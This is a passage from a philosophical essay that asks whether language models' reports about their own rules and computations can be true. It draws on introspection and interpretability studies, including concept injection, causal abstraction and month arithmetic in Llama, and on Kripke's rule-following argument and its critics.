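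The weights GPT-4o reported correlated at .54 with the weights that best fitted its choices, and GPT-4o-mini's correlated at .50 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The models couldn't have got this from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only .10 and −.01. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models had not learned in the experiment, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. The failure of such training with GPT-3 therefore doesn't generalize, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

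Plunkett and colleagues describe their models as reporting on internal processes, but they calculated the weights from the models' choices and didn't look inside the models. Weights can fit a person's choices even if the person doesn't multiply and add anything. A buyer who recalls flats she has liked and picks the option most like them could make choices that the same five weights fit well. So the experiment shows that the models' reports partly match a pattern in their choices. Correlation is also a weak test, since a model that reported exactly half of every weight would still score 1.

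To test a report about a network's internal activity, researchers have to intervene on that activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same model reading "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its next word changed, for example from "France" to "Italy". They then trained a copy of the model to predict the results of such interventions. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, predicted the exact result 64.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the model without this training.

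This condition is more demanding than the others because the correct answer depends on what the network does when someone changes its internal state. But the copy's statements aren't quite reports about itself, because training changed only the copy, so a correct prediction about the original could be wrong about the copy. Predicting that one replacement will turn "France" into "Italy" also falls well short of stating the rule the model uses.

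In another part of the study, the researchers trained models to describe what activates a given internal feature, using descriptions from an automated tool as the correct answers. Some of the tool's descriptions were poor, and in one test the trained model's descriptions predicted features' activity slightly better on average than the tool's did. A model can therefore be scored down for a true description, because whether a description is true depends on what the feature responds to, and the tool's descriptions are only evidence of that.

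### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal state and checked whether it could report the change. He found a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and then identify the concept. If it mentioned the word first, it might have noticed the word in its own output.

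Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective layer and strength. Without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so its successes were very unlikely to be guesses. The experiment can't confirm anything else the model said about an injected thought, such as that it felt "overly intense". A report that a thought is about dust is also much simpler than a report of a rule.

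Lindsey also injected random patterns, which didn't come from any word. At a high strength, Opus 4.1 claimed to detect these in 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey could check whether those claims were right, because he knew when he had made an injection. But the model also named concepts, and he couldn't check the names because he didn't know what the patterns meant, if they meant anything. If nothing determines what a pattern is about, the model's answer is neither correct nor incorrect, like the diarist's second "S". So it makes sense to grade detection and naming separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study with a similar prompt, has one set of grading instructions for whether the model detected a thought and another for whether it also identified the thought.

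### Whether a model has an advantage over outsiders

Several of these studies test whether a model can describe itself better than another model can describe it, an advantage researchers call privileged access. This advantage would need an explanation if it exists, but it is separate from whether the model's description is true. A doctor may describe a patient's heartbeat better than the patient does, and the patient's description may still be true.

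Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful to predictors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Some of this advantage may come from notes a model writes for itself before answering, which the other model didn't have. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such notes, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five families. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of interventions on Qwen3-8B better than a Llama model with the same training did, by 64.0% to 54.1%.

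Both results have another possible explanation. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so it may predict itself well for the same reason that an identical twin would. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes this into account. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For pairs of sentences where one is grammatical and the other isn't, they measured a model's preference directly as

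log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If it had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near twin.

The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model made no further difference. Li and colleagues' study of feature descriptions fits this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 for describing its own features, while the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 for describing the same ones. Together, these studies give good evidence that a model can describe itself better than unrelated models can, but little evidence that it can do so better than close relatives. Lindsey's injections are better evidence that a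 model can report on its internal state, because he changed the state during the trial and the report changed with it.

Song and colleagues' result doesn't make the models' answers false. Most models did well at choosing the grammatical sentence, whether tested by their answers or by their probabilities, yet the two methods agreed only weakly about which pairs they got right. The researchers judge a model's answers by its probabilities. But "which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, so a model that picks the grammatical sentence has answered correctly even if it gives the other sentence a higher probability. The probabilities would be the right standard for a question about the model, such as which sentence it is more likely to produce.

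### Why the conditions disagree

Suppose the digit system in the refund example, which counts the digits before the decimal point, could describe its own rule. The table shows how three possible descriptions would fare.

| Stated rule for sending a request on | Is it the company's rule? | Does it predict the system's decisions? | Does it describe what causes them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is over $100 | Yes | For every amount except $100.00 | No |
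| The refund is $100 or more | No | Yes, if people write amounts in the usual way | No |
| The amount has three digits before the decimal point | No | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter who compared the descriptions with the company's rule would accept only the one that predicts the decisions worst. An experimenter who tested the descriptions' predictions on ordinary requests would probably accept all three, unless one of the requests was for exactly $100.00. More test cases would help, since a single request for "$085.00" would distinguish the last two descriptions.

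Testing more cases doesn't always show whether a report is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 fits the rule of addition and predicts the answer to every sum that Haiku gets right, but the claim is still false if the circuit account is correct. Two different methods of adding can give the same answer to every possible sum, so no number of correct answers would show which one a model had used. Even a mistake might not show this. A pupil who forgot to carry when adding 36 and 59 would get 85, but so might a model that found the last digit correctly and made its rough estimate ten too low. Mayne and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect the false claim either, because predictors can already add. If they got every sum right without the explanation, the formula would divide zero by zero.

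A true description of the causes can also be a poor predictor of a model's answers. This happens with "hate" in the film review, where another word can produce the same answer, and with a model whose answers vary at random.

The right comparison depends on what the model has claimed. "Wudsy objects are triangles or rectangles" is a claim about the task, so it should be checked against the experimenter's rule. "I would send on any refund over $100" is a claim about how the system would decide across cases, so its decisions make it true or false. "I sent this one on because it was over $100" is a guidance claim, which is true only if the amount being over $100 helped produce the decision. Behaviour can be good evidence for a guidance claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. This leaves open whether the causes inside a system can settle which of several rules it followed.

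### Whether a lucky match is enough

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate and grounded in the state it describes. The state must also affect the report from inside the network, so a model that infers it is thinking about bread from its own repeated mentions of bread doesn't qualify. The model must also register the state in some way before reporting it. If an injected activation pattern pushes a model towards the word "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having registered anything. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

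Only accuracy concerns whether the report is true. The report of the model that inferred its preoccupation from its own output would be true, just as a man who hears himself shouting can correctly conclude that he is in a bad mood. The other conditions concern how the report came about, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the next one, because ungrounded reports will be true only as often as chance or the model's training allows.

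Some reports include a claim about how they were produced. Suppose a model answers "I detect an injected thought about dust" on every trial, whatever the researcher does. When she injects "dust", there is an injected thought about dust, but the model hasn't detected it, because it would have given the same answer without the injection. The answer is therefore wrong about the detecting, though it would have been true if the model had said only "there is an injected thought about dust".

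"I applied the rule" is true only if the rule helped to produce the output, but it can be true even if a different process produced the report. Suppose the trained refund system sends on a $240 request by comparing the amount with 100, then attaches an explanation that it would attach to any decision, including one caused by a fault. The explanation is true of that request, but the system's explanations are not reliable evidence of how it makes decisions.

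A report can also be grounded and false. In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the word appeared. This time, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but was false because Lindsey had put the word there.

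## Whether a computation settles which rule it carries out

Researchers who check a model's stated rule against its internal activity assume that the activity settles which rule the model followed. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no fact about a person settles which rule she is following, and he extended the argument to machines. If he was right, someone could know everything about a network's computation and still be unable to tell which rule it carried out.

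### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument starts from a paradox in §201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people could interpret the rule to fit anything they did. In an earlier remark, a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding 2 writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 after 1000, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Later in §201, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding, and many readers think he rejected it. Kripke presented his version as the argument that had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and he doubted whether Wittgenstein would have endorsed it.

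Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68+57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If the sceptic is right about what she meant, she should have answered 5. Her earlier sums all fit both plus and the sceptic's function, so they don't show that he is wrong. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what made it true that she meant plus. This isn't a question about evidence, because Kripke allows her to know everything about her past behaviour and thoughts.

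She might reply that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has only counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless one of the heaps combined to make it had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret a rule for carrying digits in the same way, or any other instruction she might have given herself.

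### Dispositions and machines

Another reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Her dispositions include how she would answer sums she never does. This reply suits language models even better than people, because a model's weights fix the probability of every possible next token after any text the model can take in. The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore settle what it would do with a sum that nobody has ever typed.

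Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, and a language model can only take in text up to a maximum length. The person's dispositions therefore fit both addition and a rule that differs from addition only for numbers too long for her to read. A defender of the dispositional view can say that she would give the right sum if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person with a much larger brain would say. We can't just stipulate that the extra capacity would let her carry out what she meant, because what she meant is the point at issue.

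People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as regularly forgetting to carry. If what they mean by "plus" is whatever function matches their answers, then those answers are not mistakes, because they are correct for that function. Kripke's basic objection was that what someone means by "plus" determines what she ought to answer, whereas a disposition determines only what she will answer.

Someone might instead build an adding machine and say that by "plus" he means the function it computes. But the machine is also finite, and it can break down. Suppose a gear slips and the machine gives 5 for 68 and 57. Kripke argued that whether this is a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. If the designer wanted the gear to slip at that point, the machine is working correctly. An engineer who took it apart could find that the gear slips, but would need to know the designer's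 intentions to call that a fault. If those intentions determine what counts as the machine working correctly, the machine can't also be what makes it true that the designer meant plus.

### Sums longer than any in training

Nobody programmed a trained network to add, so it is harder to say what would count as a breakdown in one. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make the question concrete with an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They gave several small language models further training on sums whose numbers had at most a set number of digits, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In "assisted" versions, they added a numerical code for each number to the ordinary text and trained the network to track things such as digit positions and carries.

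| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct with 1 or 2 more digits | Correct with 3 or 4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, assisted | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, assisted | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
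| Qwen3-0.6B, assisted | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |

Some models added poorly even within the trained length. GPT-2 small, trained on numbers of up to six digits, got only 30% of such sums right without assistance. But Llama-3.2-1B got nearly all its sums right up to 15 digits and nearly all wrong after that. It might be adding but making errors when the numbers are long, or it might be correctly applying a rule that covers only numbers of up to 15 digits.

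Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not acquired the rule of addition. Longer numerals don't change the rule, so the researchers would expect a model that had acquired it to keep applying it, or at least to get worse gradually. They acknowledge that their test mixes two abilities, representing longer numerals and applying the rule to them. A person who knows how to add will also fail if the digits are too small to read.

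Llama-3.2-1B can get a 17-digit sum wrong without any chip malfunctioning by its engineers' specification. The chips can do every multiplication correctly, and the weights still yield the wrong sum.

The training doesn't settle which rule the network carries out either, because it rewarded addition and the bounded rule equally. The researchers wanted the model to add, so by their standard the wrong sums are errors. But they would have wanted the same of a network that had memorized its answers, so what they wanted doesn't show which rule this one carries out. The designer of Kripke's machine had a purpose for each gear, so his intentions could determine which part had failed, whereas the researchers had a purpose only for the network's answers.

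How the network is organized might help more. Suppose it uses one mechanism to add two digits and a carry at every place, but the digits of longer numbers reach that mechanism misaligned. "Addition with errors" would be a good description, because the fault lies outside the adding mechanism and aligning the digits would correct the sums. If the network has instead learned a separate mechanism for each of 15 places, it has none for the sixteenth, and the bounded rule describes it better. The first network has the kind of shared state that Evans required for tacit knowledge of a rule.

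Barman and colleagues trained an assisted version of Qwen3-0.6B, with explicit labels for each digit's column. It got 34% of sums right with three or four extra digits, while the ordinary version got none, so how a network keeps track of columns clearly matters. But the assisted version was trained separately, so its result doesn't show that the ordinary version had a sound adding mechanism. The researchers also tried to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity just before it answered sums with numbers below 1,000. They succeeded 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. They succeeded 84.8% of the time with the assisted version, but its accuracy still collapsed on long numbers.

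Better evidence of this sort could give us good reason to prefer one description to the other, but it would not show that an answer to a 17-digit sum was a mistake. For any network, there is a rule that requires exactly what the network does, including all its wrong sums. The network is always right by that rule, so the rule is no use as a standard, just as "whatever is going to seem right to me" was no use to Wittgenstein's diarist. If the network can make mistakes at all, something must make addition theEstandard for its answers rather than the rule that fits its behaviour perfectly.

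### Whether a wall can run a program

Philosophers of computation have a similar problem. On a simple account, an object runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that they come in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on this account, almost any complex object runs any program.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. As the molecules in a wall move, the wall passes through four slightly different states, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄. If we call w₁ and w₃ "A", and w₂ and w₄ "B", the wall has gone through A, B, A, B and so has run the program. We can do the same for a longer program by labelling more states of the wall. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time.

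David Chalmers replied that such a list describes only what happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened otherwise. A calculator that gives 95 for 36 and 59 would have given 96 if someone had entered 60 instead of 59. Nothing comparable is true of the wall. He also required the object to divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the same way.

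Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement precise. A *causal abstraction* is a mapping from a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm, such that interventions on the two have matching effects. Write L for the network and H for the algorithm. An intervention *i* changes something inside the network, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Run gives all the values that result when a computation finishes, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The condition is that

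τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(ᵢ)).

We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both procedures must give the same outcome.

The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, then the faces, then the two results. Suppose a network is given two circles, a smile and a frown, and correctly answers no. Researchers replace the part of its activity that is supposed to record "the faces differ" with the corresponding part from a run in which both faces smiled. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to yes.

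*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't establish where in the network a step takes place. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires each step of the algorithm to have its own block of the network's variables. Trained networks rarely meet this requirement. In a network trained on the shapes and faces, researchers could find no groups of neurons that stood for the separate comparisons. They did find both comparisons after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity, which left the network itself unchanged.

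More elaborate redescriptions are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one part compares the shapes, another computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies that answer. No part compares only the faces, but we can work out whether they match from the other two results. For example, if the shapes match and the final answer is yes, the faces match too. So one translation describes the circuit as comparing the faces in a separate step. But to imitate a change to the shape comparison alone, an experimenter has to rewire the part that computes the final answer as well. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does, in a minimal sense, and that the algorithm may just be a poor explanation of what the circuit does.

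### Too many mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any translation they like, causal abstraction leads back to Searle's wall. Take any network and any algorithm that give the same outputs on a task. Some translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, as long as four further conditions hold:

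- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps complete information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result covers the interventions researchers normally use, which put the network into states that its own inputs can produce. Roughly, if a layer still contains all the information in the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the result of any step of the algorithm from it. When someone changes that step, the translation can map the change to a state of the layer that leads to the answer the algorithm would then give, so the translation carries out the algorithm's steps in place of the network.

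If every translation counted, guidance claims would be worthless. Suppose Haiku met the conditions for two-digit sums. Its statement that it had carried the 1 would then be true, but so would a statement that it had added the tens before the ones. No account of how it reached a right answer could be false, as long as the network was large enough for the steps.

The experiments go further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a single internal step, which records the order of the names. They trained a flexible translation between this algorithm and models from the Pythia family. The translation matched the effects of interventions 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. These untrained models can't do the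 task, so they had no algorithm for it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Even in these networks, they found that explanations are not unique. Several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the test of matching interventions, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the same network.

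Some of this is harmless. A network can have two circuits that are each enough to produce the answer, just as a film review can contain two words that are each enough to make it negative. Two descriptions can also both be true if one is more detailed than the other. It is a problem when two algorithms with incompatible steps both pass.

### Which mappings to allow

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. With these, Sutter and colleagues no longer got a perfect match for untrained models. In the largest Pythia model they used, the match improved as the model learned to complete the sentences and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as we would expect of a real algorithm. The restriction also has some basis in how networks work. Layers typically begin by multiplying their input by a table of weights, so later layers can easily use information that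 a linear translation can find.

But some networks may use information that isn't stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a plainly non-linear form, though they know of no large language model in which a step of an algorithm takes such a form. Requiring translations to be linear could therefore miss steps that a network uses, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. The principle for a guidance claim still seems clear, though how to test it does not. The steps it describes must be differences that later parts of the network respond to when it runs normally, not differences that exist only in the researchers' translation and so have no effect on the network.

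Another remedy, which addresses Kripke's problem directly, is to prefer simpler algorithms. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that fits the shapes-and-faces algorithm except for one pair of items, which it treats as matching when they don't. The network can naturally be described as misrepresenting this pair, or as perfectly fitting a slightly different algorithm that has the exception built in, in which case it makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because it predicts better, or because some larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it.

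Kripke had already considered the appeal to simplicity in the case of plus and quus. He thought that simplicity could help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but couldn't supply a fact if there was none. This is an objection to using simplicity to establish that the odd answer is a mistake. It is a weaker objection to using simplicity to choose between two accounts of how a network reached an answer, because those accounts are hypotheses about a fact, namely the network's causal organization.

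Another test is whether a mapping works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training. Geiger and colleagues apply the same test to a child who succeeds with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell them apart. Testing new cases is a good way to detect translations that rely on memorization. It can't show that a rule holds without limit, because each new test adds only a finite number of cases. Barman and colleagues make this argument about tests of language models in general.

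Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as a model from *explanatorily faithful* ones, whose intermediate steps also closely match the model's activity at each layer. They argue that every model has a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. A guidance claim should have to be explanatorily faithful, because Haiku's story about carrying gives the right outputs but the wrong steps. The uniqueness claim is harder to accept, given what Méloux and colleagues found. Even if it is true, explanatory faithfulness is defined for a model over some range of inputs, so an explanation that was unique for numbers of up to 15 digits could still leave open which rule the model had for longer ones.

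### Six months after August

A study of Llama-3.1-8B shows that intervention can distinguish between two methods that give the same answers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January. This suggested a model might answer by moving six places round the circle, which is arithmetic modulo 12. Alternatively, it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

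Both methods give February, so the model's answers do little to show which one it uses. The methods differ in their intermediate results. For example, two months after January and three months after December are both March. Addition modulo 12 gives 3 in both cases, while ordinary addition gives 3 for the first and 15 for the second.

The researchers located the part of the model's activity that carried the result, separately for months and for plain sums. They then copied that activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum. When they copied it from "six months after August", the model tended to answer the sum with 14. Across the months questions, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Questions that had the same month as their answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15, led to different numbers.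 When the researchers copied activity from 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

Some of Llama's wrong answers also fitted this account. It often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but when Feucht and colleagues copied its activity on these questions into an addition problem, it gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. It had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

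The researchers could find a circle of months at the word "August", but the model didn't seem to use it for adding. At the end of the question, where the model combines the month with the number, they couldn't reliably find a circle of months until several layers after the total had appeared. They found a set of circles for ordinary numbers there instead. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, explains in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* how the model uses these circles to add 6 and 8. One circle records whether a number is even or odd, another its remainder after division by 5, another its last digit, and so on. The model adds on each circle separately, and the combined results identify 14. A group of 28 neurons in one layer performs much of this computation. When the researchers switched those neurons off, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%.

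This evidence comes from one model, and the method for locating the total searched only for linear patterns. Goodfire also notes that in one experiment, the researchers set the total by adjusting the circles directly and had to use values many times larger than natural ones. They didn't need such large values when they copied activity from one question to another. The copying experiment is also a good answer to the worry about flexible translations, because the researchers had not trained their mapping to turn a question about months into the number 14.

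If Llama reported that it had counted August as 8, added 6 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, there would be good evidence for its guidance claim. The evidence wouldn't support a further claim that it had subtracted 12 from 14, because the researchers didn't study how it gets from 14 to February. It may have learned separately that 2 and 14 both go with February.

### Doubts about the steps and doubts about the rule

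The results about mappings mainly cast doubt on guidance claims, because they concern different ways of producing the same outputs. The months study shows that these results don't rule out such claims, since some accounts of the steps fail once a mapping has to pick out states that the network uses.

Kripke's sceptic could ask of each step whether a state that researchers call a carried 1 would also behave like one in a sum with hundred-digit numbers. But Haiku's claim was about 36+59. It is true only if the 6 and the 9 caused a state that would have been absent if the last digits had added up to less than 10, and that state raised the tens digit. Researchers could test both conditions on this sum and others close to it, without knowing what Haiku would do with a hundred digits.

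Guidance claims can also be false when the prompt states the rule. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a digit-by-digit method for adding and asked it to write out each step before the total. It got 90 out of 100 sums of five-digit numbers right, but its steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. For the other 66, "I got this by following your method" would have been false, even though the answer was what the method required.

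The identity claim is more vulnerable to Kripke's argument. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months, because the totals are always small. If so, the rule for months might use the whole sum or only its last two digits. The two rules give the same answer to every question in the study, which went up to 24 months ahead. For 96 months after August, however, the whole sum, 104, gives August, while the last two digits, 04, give April.

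Someone could ask Llama that question and test for any other specific rival rule that differs from addition on numbers the model can take in. Inspecting the network also helps, because a machine that computes quus has to respond to whether a number has reached 57. If nothing in the network does, it isn't computing quus for the numbers it can take in. But no test or inspection can exclude a rule that differs from addition only on numbers too long for the network to take in, because the network does nothing with those numbers. So the computation alone isn't enough to make an identity claim about addition over all numbers true.

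A claim about a limited range of cases is easier to settle. A refund system can process every amount the company's policy covers, so there are no amounts beyond its reach on which a rival rule could give a different result. Even then, the policy, not the computation, makes the digit system's treatment of a $100.00 refund an error. Similarly, Llama-3.2-1B's answer to a 17-digit sum is exactly what its weights produce, and it is wrong because the task was to give the sum.

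## Whether public practice supplies the standard of correctness

When Llama-3.2-1B gets long sums wrong, its answers are wrong by the standard of addition, which no AI company set. Children learn to add from people who show them examples, mark their answers and ask them to explain their working, and those people learned the same way. On one influential reading of Wittgenstein, this shared practice of teaching, correcting and justifying makes 125 the right answer to 68+57. The practice would then provide a standard that doesn't depend on how things seem to one speaker, which the diarist lacked. But philosophers who think practice matters disagree about what it contributes.

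### Kripke's community

Kripke accepted his sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus", so he had to explain how people can sensibly say that she does. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) divides Kripke's answer into two parts. In the first, Kripke replaces truth conditions with *assertibility conditions*, the circumstances in which speakers are entitled to say something. "Jones means addition by 'plus'" then need not correspond to any fact, as long as there are roughly settled circumstances for saying it and saying it has a use in people's lives.

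Kripke then argues that these circumstances involve other people. Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree often enough with the ones Smith is inclined to give, and Smith might then trust Jones to work the till. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives a similar example: we judge that someone means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. Kripke thinks that if we consider a person entirely on her own, there are no circumstances in which we could say that she was inclined to answer 125 but should have answered 5. Other people's answers give us something to compare hers with, which lets us call an answer wrong.

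Boghossian doubts that the conditions really involve a community. If Smith knows he is drunk, it would be absurd for him to require Jones to agree with him, so the condition has to be that Jones agrees with Smith when Smith is adding reliably. But to add reliably is to give the sum, so the condition is just that Jones has given the sum in reply to most of the questions people have asked him. It doesn't involve anyone else's answers. Kripke can't object that this takes the meaning of "sum" for granted, because he describes the practice in ordinary words too, and he never denied that there are facts about what two numbers add up to.

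Applying this condition to a language model shows how much being entitled to say something can differ from its being true. People who only type short sums into Llama-3.2-1B would be entitled to say that it adds, while people who type long ones would not, even though they all use the same network. Kripke could accept this, since he denied that there was any further fact for them to disagree about. But a user who asks whether the model really applied the rule wants to know something that doesn't depend on what other users type.

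A more general difficulty is that whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are none about which sentences are true. "Haiku carried the 1" would be neither true nor false, even if researchers understood the network completely. Boghossian argues that this makes Kripke's position unstable. To claim that some sentences state no facts, Kripke needs truth to be a real property that those sentences can't have. But if meaning isn't a matter of fact, neither is whether a sentence has that property. Wright (1984) also doubts that anyone could accept Kripke's solution, or that it is even coherent. The argument is hard to assess quickly, but anyone who wants to know what makes a report true has a good reason to look for a different account of practice.

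### Baker and Hacker's alternative

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought there was no gap between a rule and its applications for a community to fill. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, quotes their view that "the rule and nothing but the rule determines what is correct". They held that a rule is *internally related* to the acts that accord with it, meaning that it wouldn't be the same rule if different acts accorded with it. Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 isn't adding 2, because writing 1002 there is part of what adding 2 is. By contrast, the number of people who obey a road sign could change without changing what the sign means.

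On this view, a person shows her grasp of a rule by applying it on many occasions, explaining it and correcting her slips. Baker and Hacker say that the practice must be *sharable*, so that other people could learn the technique and judge whether she had used it correctly, but nobody else has to take part in it. They object to defining correctness by what the majority does, because 125 would then be the right answer to 68 + 57 only as long as most people said so.

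Malcolm replies that a rule by itself determines nothing. He cites an example from Wittgenstein's lectures in which people multiplying thousand-digit numbers get different results after a certain point, and their checks differ too. Wittgenstein asks whether there would be a right result and answers, "This has ceased to be a calculation." Two pupils with the same training could in principle continue any formula differently. According to Malcolm, formulas work as rules only because this hardly ever happens.

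The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baker and Hacker accept that without agreement there would be no *common* concept of addition, and Malcolm accepts that people don't consult one another before adding. They disagree mainly about whether a person who has been alone since birth could have rules of her own. Baker and Hacker think she could, and Malcolm thinks she could not. Language models aren't in that position, because they are trained on text written by people who already share a language. Both sides can therefore say that when Haiku wrote "carry", the word had a correct use that Haiku did not help establish.

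### Whether everyone can be wrong

A stronger view is that a community's agreement *is* correctness. Crispin Wright defended it in a 1980 book, writing that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet", though Boghossian notes that Wright later seems to have given it up. McDowell (1984) described a consequence of Wright's reading as "a kind of idealism", the name for views on which how things are depends on minds. The view also seems to repeat the diarist's problem on a larger scale, because if whatever seems right to all of us is right, then we can't talk about being right in the community's case either.

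According to Boghossian, Blackburn (1984) and other critics objected that it is coherent to suppose that every member of a community could independently misapply a word. Boghossian agrees, but thinks a defender could accept the point, admit that communal agreement isn't what we ordinarily mean by truth, and offer it as the best available substitute.

His own objection is that the substitute gets the meanings of words wrong. On a dark night he might call a cow a horse, if it looked enough like one. So might 17,000 other people, since whatever fools him will probably fool people like him. If the community's responses decide what "horse" applies to, then it correctly applied to the cow, and it means something like "horse, or horsey-looking cow in the dark". The defender could count only the responses people give in good light. But then the restriction to good light is what excludes the cow,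 and the defender could apply it to one person's responses without mentioning a community.

This objection only partly applies to Kripke, because he said only that agreement entitles people to call an answer right, not that it makes the answer right.

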